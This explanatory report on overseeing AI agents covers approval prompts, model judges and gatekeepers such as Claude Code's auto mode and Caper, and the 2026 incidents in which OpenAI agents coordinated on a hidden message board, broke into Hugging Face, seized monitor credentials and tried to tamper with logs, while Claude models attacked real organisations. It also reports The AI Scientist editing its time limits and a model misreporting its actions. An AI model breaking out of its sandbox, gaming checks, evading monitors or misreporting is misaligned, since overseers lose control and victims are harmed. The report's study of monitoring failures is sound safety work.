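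Reversible steps can also lead up to an irreversible one. In the invoice example, the agent could copy the raw rows into a file without triggering a prompt, because the user could delete the file. The user would get a prompt only when the agent tried to send the file, and would not see the copying, which was the step that mattered, unless the prompt included the history.

### Reviewing afterwards

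Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes lets it run without interruption, and the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study discussed this kind of oversight most. They compared the old and new code, ran tests or asked another model to check the result. This saves less time than it might seem to, because the developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own. When they asked the agent to fix one fault, they often felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

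The final result may also not show how the agent reached it. Passi and Singh describe the company Sakana AI's tests of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only a finished experiment would not know that the system had changed the conditions. In the biology laboratory, too, closer review showed that some seemingly complete results came from shortcuts or misaligned data.

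A reviewer needs a record of the agent's actions as well as the result. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting log of these actions. But 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much information to take in.

A company could check a random sample instead. Reviewing 5% of the 1,000 hourly actions at two minutes each would take 100 minutes of reviewers' time every hour. If 1% of actions were wrong, the sample would contain about one bad action every two hours. That would be enough to estimate the error rate over a few weeks, but no one would review the other 95% of bad actions. A reviewer who found a bad action could correct it only if it was still reversible, so she could restore an edited file but couldn't take back an email to the auditor.

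## Using one model to review or approve another

A company that can afford human review of only 5% of an agent's actions may be able to have a second model check all of them. Companies use models both as judges, which grade outputs, and as gatekeepers, which allow or block an agent's actions. An error rate of one in a thousand matters more for a gatekeeper, because a single wrongly allowed action could delete a customer database, while a judge's occasional wrong grades barely change the average score.

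### How researchers test model judges

Researchers usually have people grade some of the same outputs and count how often the judge gives the same grade. This percentage can be high by chance. Suppose a judge and a doctor each accept 90 of 100 answers. Even if both picked their 90 at random, they would agree on about 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa,

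κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the judge and the doctor agree on 90 of the 100 answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Two people grading the same answers also disagree, so a model judge's kappa means little without the kappa between people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people each decided whether 30 responses broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), almost as often as people who labelled the same responses agreed with each other (88.9%, κ = 0.76).

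The comparison can also show that a judge with low agreement is doing about as well as a human expert. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when users disagree with them. On one of its classifications, the judge's agreement with an expert was only 0.52, but two experts' agreement with each other was only 0.54. The judge's labels could still be unreliable, because experts who often disagree can't all be right.

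When several experts grade the same outputs, researchers also have to decide what counts as agreement between the judge and the experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a lenient standard that gets easier to meet as more experts are added.

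Agreement figures also don't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The raters considered 28% of the answers wrong, and the judge rejected 97% of these. But it also rejected 15% of the answers that the raters considered correct, for instance when an answer was accurate but lacked detail. This judge would be a good filter for answers that go to clients. A judge with the opposite fault could have the same 88.3% agreement but accept 39% of the wrong answers, which would make it dangerous for that use.

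### Biases of model judges

Earlier research found that model judges favour longer answers and, when comparing several answers, favour those in certain positions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, cite this work and note that people sometimes have the same biases. A developer can check for position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often its choice changes. Length bias is harder to isolate because a longer answer may be better.

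Judge models also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' written answers to hard exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and to see which models tended to make the same mistakes.

In one study, every model used as a judge gave higher scores to models that were more like itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version (41% compared with 51%). Other studies have found that models also rate their own outputs too generously.

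Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how a model can misgrade other models without favouritism. They simulated judges that mark an answer as correct if it matches their own. Such a judge accepts mistakes it shares with the other model and rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. The judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. This is a problem for a developer who uses an older, cheaper model to grade a new one, because the judge is most likely to be wrong where the new model has improved.

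### Judging errors that depend on context

People are most needed to catch contextual errors, and there is less evidence on how well judges handle these. The closest test is *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which asked judges whether an AI agent had revealed private information or left out something it should have included. For example, whether disclosing an illness is a leak depends on who is told and what the patient expects.

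The judges' average agreement with labels the researchers audited was 0.45 for leaks and 0.29 for omissions. Agreement rose to 0.54 and 0.37 when the judges had people's ratings of another response for comparison, and to 0.59 and 0.47 when they also had people's ratings of the response they were grading. Even then, the judges often differed from the audited labels, especially on omissions. To detect an omission, a judge must first work out what the situation required.

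A judge can also agree well with people on average but handle some groups of cases badly. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had models answer riddles from many cultures and compared judges' marks with those of human annotators. In one setting, the judges' agreement with people on accuracy was about 0.8, close to the agreement between people, but ranged from 0.65 for Swahili riddles to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan ones. A company that tested its judge mainly in European languages might not notice that it was much less reliable in Swahili.

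Missing information causes some contextual errors. In the earlier penicillin example, a judge could discover the allergy only if it received the child's notes, so the information the hospital gives the judge may matter more than the hospital's choice of model. The same problem arises with gatekeepers.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of one model approving another's actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, so users who want to approve actions themselves have to switch it off.

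As Anthropic described the system in March 2026, a classifier reviews every action except edits inside the project and actions that change nothing. The classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, which keeps the cost down.

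The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't influence the classifier to make a bad decision. Removing the file and web page contents protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to hijack an agent. But without this information, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

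When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, whereas a person who refuses a sound request may hold up the work.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error measured | After the first stage | After both stages |
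|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday risk, but it comes from only 52 actions. If nine got through, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

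In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for users who skipped all prompts, but arguably worse for those who reviewed every action carefully.

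### How auto mode compares with people

Few users seem to review that carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, which blocked 89%. Unlike the testers' refusal rate, auto mode's block rate did not fall in longer sessions. As Willison pointed out, auto mode would still have let 11% through.

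Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those. Blocking every command that either auto mode or the testers refused would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People working on their own projects might have caught more.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injection 720 times against each of three Claude models in auto mode and never succeeded. But even with no permission checks, such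 attacks succeeded against recent Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

### Where auto mode missed most dangerous actions

Auto mode did far worse on ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for *Measuring the Permission Gate* in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or level of risk was not. For example, an agent might have to clean up old files without knowing which ones. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the agent's actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

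Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

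Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They published it in April 2026, before some of Anthropic's changes, so the current miss rate may be lower. The 89% figure comes from commands that a careful reader would recognise as dangerous at once. Auto mode is much less reliable when the danger depends on what the user meant, so a user still can't expect it to stop 89% of all dangerous actions.

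### Judging a command by its effects

A gatekeeper can also miss a danger that doesn't appear in the text it receives. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. What the command deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. The command is identical in both cases, so a gatekeeper that reads only the command can't tell them apart.

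Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, disconnects the workspace from the network and runs the command there. It then gives an approver model a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

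| What the approver model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the approver could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the safe tasks. Claude Code's auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked few commands, whether safe or dangerous, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with Caper and kept the same models, that share fell to 6.9%.

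They also tested a system that left the agent to check and undo its own changes. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. In the other 36 it undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. This supports having a separate reviewer decide whether to accept changes before they become permanent.

Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about a tenth of the time volunteers needed with the most informative approval prompt in Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' experiment. But Caper can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, such as an email, so it has to block the network during the trial run. A malicious program could also detect the trial and delay its harmful actions until the trial ended. Wu and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they designed the twin tasks themselves.

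### Model review compared with human approval and rules

Auto mode blocks the actions it classifies as dangerous, but a model can instead refer them to a person. Yan used this design for one group of participants in the August 2026 experiment on user-written rules. A model allowed some of the agent's 18 actions and referred the rest to the participant.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
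|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model decided which actions needed approval | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The agent completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs, including 94.1% when people approved everything and 96.9% with the model's help. The rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the model's review did, by 14.5 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

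The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. People then approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions when the prompts appeared, so every failure in that group came from the human reviewers. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three necessary ones.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 84% of the people in this group allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and they may well have wanted it. Only 30% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. The model could identify which actions the user had requested, but only the user could decide whether an unrequested one was welcome. The experiment also used one fixed set of model decisions on a scripted day, so it is weak evidence of how often such a model would miss something in real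 use.

### Why a second model may add less than it seems

If one reviewer misses 10% of errors and another also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% will get past both. That is true only if their misses are independent. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an error is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 1% when their misses are independent (r = 0), 5.5% when the correlation is r = 0.5, and 10% when r = 1. Of every ten errors the first reviewer misses, the second would catch nine at r = 0, four or five at r = 0.5, and none at r = 1.

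Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

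Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models that were both right appear to share an error. This could explain part of the similarity between the best models, but probably not all of it. Goel and colleagues used a different measure, compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

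Both studies used models released by early 2025 and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. Newer work on models used as judges also finds correlated errors. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If two reviewing models each missed 10% of dangerous actions and their misses had that correlation, 2.9% of dangerous actions would get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

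Adding more judges helps less and less. If n judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation r, they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For ten judges and r = 0.21, that is about 3.5, the figure that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim report. A hundred judges would be worth about 4.6, and no number of them would be worth five. Treating them as independent can also lead to false conclusions. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

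One argument for keeping people involved is that they may make different mistakes from a model. In Anthropic's experiment, the correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's works out to only about 0.09. But the testers approved so many dangerous commands of every kind that they would have added almost nothing as second reviewers. A second reviewer has to be reasonably good at the task as well as make different mistakes from the first.

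### Who checks the checker

The case for model review is strong when the alternative is a tired person or no reviewer. A model can read every action of every agent without becoming less attentive after many prompts. It can also find faults that experts consider serious, as the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations did.

Models can give different answers to the same input. Yan had a model classify ten ambiguous software tools ten times each by what they could do, such as deleting data or sending messages. Five of the ten received different labels on different runs, while ten clear-cut tools received the same labels every time. A company that tests a reviewing model only once on each hard case may get a misleading result.

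It is harder to find out what a gatekeeper misses. Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using another model to grade the harm. The grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the gatekeeper, the safety system and the grader all fail to recognise the same kind of harm, it won't appear in either percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

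If another model grades the grader, that model needs checking too, so at some point the company needs cases whose answers it knows by other means. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. As with planted errors, a small set gives only a rough estimate. If the true miss rate is 17%, reducing the standard error to two percentage points takes about 400 dangerous actions. People still have to decide which examples are dangerous, and they can include only kinds of harm they have thought of.

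Disagreement between models can help people decide what else to check. *CulturalRiddles* found that human annotators disagreed more often on answers where the judges disagreed, so it makes sense for a person to examine those answers. But mistakes that judges share don't show up as disagreements. Suppose two judges review 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. Each misses 10% of the wrong ones, their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and neither raises false alarms. A person who reads every output on which they disagree will find 45 errors. Another 27 or 28 errors will remain among the more than 9,500 outputs that both judges accepted, and she would have to read about 350 of those outputs to find each one.

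She could reduce that number by focusing on cases where both models are likely to lack the same information, such as commands that run other files. The company could also give one of the models information the other doesn't have, as Caper does with a command's effects. That may do more to keep the models from making the same mistakes than buying the second one from a different company.

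## Noticing and stopping a system that is already running

When a gatekeeper model or a tired user lets a harmful action through, the remaining protection is to stop the agent before it does more harm. Someone has to notice the problem, someone with the authority to stop the agent has to hear about it and decide to act, and the stop mechanism has to work.

These four steps come one after another, so their failures add up. If each step works 90% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all four succeed only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The delays add up too:

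total delay = time to notice + time to tell + time to decide + time to shut down

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour. Staff need two hours to notice a problem, one hour to reach the right person, half an hour to decide and half an hour to shut everything down. By then the agents have taken 4,000 actions. Halving the shutdown time would prevent 250 of them, while halving the time to notice would prevent 1,000.

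### Six alarms in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

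OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

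| When the agents acted | What they did | Who or what raised the alarm | What people stopped | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents left each other messages and reached the internet | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | No stop reported | By 26 August |
| 26–27 June | OpenAI agents took control of an internal software service | OpenAI's automated monitor, 27 June | Nothing | By 26 August |
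| Up to 4 July | Heavy agent activity made the same service fail | OpenAI's automated monitor, 5 July | The service, on 5 July | By 26 August |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's automated monitor, by 13 July | The agents' access to Hugging Face, on 13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| 19 July | OpenAI agents took over more of OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI's automated monitor, 19 July | The evaluation, from 19 July, and later the model | By 26 August |
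| From April, exact dates not given | Claude models broke into three organisations | Anthropic's review of old transcripts, 23–24 July | All of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, on 23 July | 30 July |

Most of the OpenAI dates come from its technical report of 26 August. Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's alert of 19 July or the shutdowns that followed. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

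### Noticing

Hugging Face's monitors produced signals during the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model separates real signals from routine security alerts. Most of the attackers' roughly 17,600 recorded actions led nowhere. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that succeeded.

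OpenAI reports no alert from its own monitors about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents reached the internet early on 8 July. An alert about unusual activity inside the company's own network came eleven and a half days later and led it to stop the evaluation. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on employees' coding agents and much less on research tests.

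OpenAI says the version it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour after studying this attack. A better test would be an attack that its developers had not seen.

Monitors also depend on records that the agents can't alter. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scoring program would accept their cheating. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, and that there was little sign the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers. But on 19 July the agents obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert a few hours earlier.

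Anthropic had evidence of its incidents in stored transcripts, but nobody had looked for it. The earliest breaches date from April, so at least 84 days passed before the review began on 23 July. Random spot checks would probably have missed the incidents, because they involved only six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, and a 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including even one of those. A targeted search for internet access found all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the search was automated, though people could hardly have read that many transcripts in two days.

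Anthropic reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Automated security at PyPI, the public registry for Python software, did catch one part of it, a malicious package that a Claude model had uploaded. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

### Reaching someone who can stop the system

An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders found the board again while investigating the 27 June alert. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or why it mattered. They had the agents' service rebuilt with new restrictions. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

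The people who noticed the board may not have thought it was serious. Agents leaving notes for each other sounds harmless, and on its own it might have been. It mattered because the agents also had internet access and controlled an internal service, so someone had to know about all three. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must take part in the response.

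At Hugging Face, the difficulty was getting a person's attention. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's longer report, says that several security tools produced signals but the alerts were not rated severe enough. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, an article by the security vendor Kaspersky, says the defences blocked some of the agents' attempts for several days without anyone reacting.

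The attack peaked on a Saturday, which made this worse. The agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of 320 an hour, and Kaspersky says they gained administrator rights within 13 hours. A responder who answered an alert that morning might have prevented most of the damage, but by Monday it was too late to do so. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day.

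An outsider who notices an attack may not know whom to tell. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing which model was behind the agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its agents had taken and found that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the attack.

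### Deciding

The clearest failure to act on an alert came on 27 June, when OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this episode among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

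The report doesn't give the staff's reasons, but the setting probably contributed. A test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so once the responders knew the activity came from such a test, they had an innocent explanation for it. But that explanation didn't show that the agents were staying within the test.

Responders don't need proof that something is wrong before they stop a run. Waiting for proof means stopping far too late, and a breakout can do far more harm than a needless pause.

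Under OpenAI's new procedure, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

The procedure will work only if false alarms are rare. A monitor that checks a million runs a week and wrongly flags one in 10,000 would page staff 100 times a week, or about once every 100 minutes. People who receive that many false alarms will start looking for quick reasons to dismiss them. OpenAI's report doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

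Sometimes the model itself stopped, but an operator can't count on this when the model may be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and ended its attack, but only after breaking in. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real, in all four of its runs, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

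### Making the stop work

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. One of them completed its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

The shutdown took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs that day. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that was still running. In 2025, OpenAI had needed only about 24 hours to roll back the GPT-4o update, when it knew exactly which model to replace and where.

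A stop button is of little use unless the operator knows what is running. OpenAI says it is developing a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload. Until that tool is ready, responders have to track down each copy while the others may still be active.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. Stolen passwords still work until somebody changes them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access to OpenAI's service with material that earlier agents had left there. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but couldn't turn them off. The agents had lost access to Hugging Face by the afternoon of 13 July, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping its evaluations until six days later.

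### Pauses and conditions for resuming

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, along with models derived from it. Halting the evaluation would not have been enough, because the behaviour had developed during training. OpenAI later examined the model's written reasoning from one training run and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task and that some of these attempts had earned rewards.

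OpenAI did not set a date for lifting its restrictions. It decides on each use of the models separately and requires a restricted environment, limits on network access, monitoring and review. When its report appeared in August, ExploitGym was still switched off internally, and lower-risk cyber evaluations also needed clearance to restart. OpenAI is setting thresholds for future training runs so that staff will know in advance which kinds of misbehaviour require immediate containment and which can wait until the next run.

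These conditions are more useful than a fixed pause, which could end before anyone repairs the fault. But OpenAI wrote them and decides whether it has met them. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its safety leaders, reviews the work, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation oversees it.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and to check its suppliers' test environments more rigorously, and it was discussing an outside review with METR. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the breaches led to a temporary halt in training.

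### Comparing people with automated monitors

Automated monitors raised four of the six alarms in the table, employees raised one, and Anthropic's review, which probably combined both, raised the other. These counts don't show that monitors are four times as good as employees at noticing trouble. Even if the six cases were independent and drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the monitors' share would run from 22% to 96%. They aren't independent, since five of them come from the same chain of events at OpenAI.

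The count also doesn't show how early each alarm came. OpenAI's employees noticed the message board about a month before the first automated alert in the table. OpenAI doesn't say how they noticed it, so a tool may have helped them.

A larger collection of incidents would be of limited help, because it would include only cases that somebody eventually caught. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Companies also choose what to look for and what to publish, and Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's public disclosure. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, cautions that two disclosures in nine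 days don't establish an industry pattern.

A thorough search of old records gives a fairer measure of live detection, because it can find incidents that everyone missed at the time. Anthropic's search found six runs in which a model had attacked real systems, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of them. If other companies ran similar searches, they could count how many incidents had triggered an alert and how many an employee had reported.

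Companies could also run drills in which a harmless agent breaks a rule at a random hour. They would record when a monitor flagged it, when someone with the authority to stop it was told, when that person decided what to do, and when the last copy stopped. Kaspersky recommends that security drills measure how quickly key staff respond at night and on weekends. Companies could test people and monitors on the same staged incidents to see which ones only a person caught.

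## Who is accountable for stopping a system

The person accountable for a failure to stop a harmful system in time may not be the person who had the authority to stop it. Suppose an online shop's AI agent starts charging customers twice, and the engineer on call switches it off. She has stop authority because the shop's rules let her halt any agent without asking. The head of operations is accountable because he has to explain to the board why the agent ran for six hours, and he may lose his bonus. The shop has the legal liability because the law requires it to repay its customers.

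A company can divide these roles differently, or forget to assign one. If it has no rule for who must explain a late stop, the engineer may discover afterwards that everyone assumed it was her.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper from the study of government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information.

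Publishing an incident report makes a company accountable only if someone can question the company about the report and act on the answers.

Accountability and liability can also exist without each other. A manager may lose her job over a decision that broke no law. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if nobody there made a bad decision.

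### What an organisation can delegate to a model

A model can arguably take over the job of stopping a system, but it can't be accountable for doing so. It can halt a system if software connects it to the controls, and it has the authority to do so if the organisation lets its stops stand until a named person reverses them. But to be accountable, it would also have to owe someone an explanation and be subject to consequences, and a model has nothing to lose. A person or an organisation must therefore answer for what the model does.

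Software can stop an action without asking anyone, as Claude Code's auto mode already does when it blocks commands. Software can also have the authority to do so. Whoever wrote the rule can withdraw that authority, but an engineer on call also has authority that someone else can withdraw.

The claim about explanations is weaker, because the ability to explain is a poor way to tell who can be accountable. A model can answer questions at any hour and keep a complete log. Its account of its own reasons may be wrong, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately report its actions in some of OpenAI's tests. But people also misreport their reasons, and a reviewing body can check either account against the records.

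Consequences make a bigger difference, but a model might seem to face them too. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence, and a manager may be able to reverse a model's decision to stop a system. Developers can also penalise a model in training, which changes its later behaviour, much as a fine is supposed to change a company's.

However, the developer decides whether to apply that penalty and pays for it, and retraining a model doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed. If a hospital's model failed to stop a faulty drug pump and a patient died, the family would still want to know who chose the model, who tested it and why nobody else was watching, and they wouldn't learn that from the model being retrained. The argument therefore holds for today's models, whether or not they could feel punished, because they own nothing and face only the penalties that people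 choose to apply.

### Companies and legal personhood

An actor doesn't have to be human to be accountable. Companies are accountable, and Bovens says the actor may be an organisation. But a court can take a company's money, a regulator can withdraw its licence, and a parliament can call its directors to testify. Lawmakers would have to make similar measures possible for an AI system before it could be accountable in the same way.

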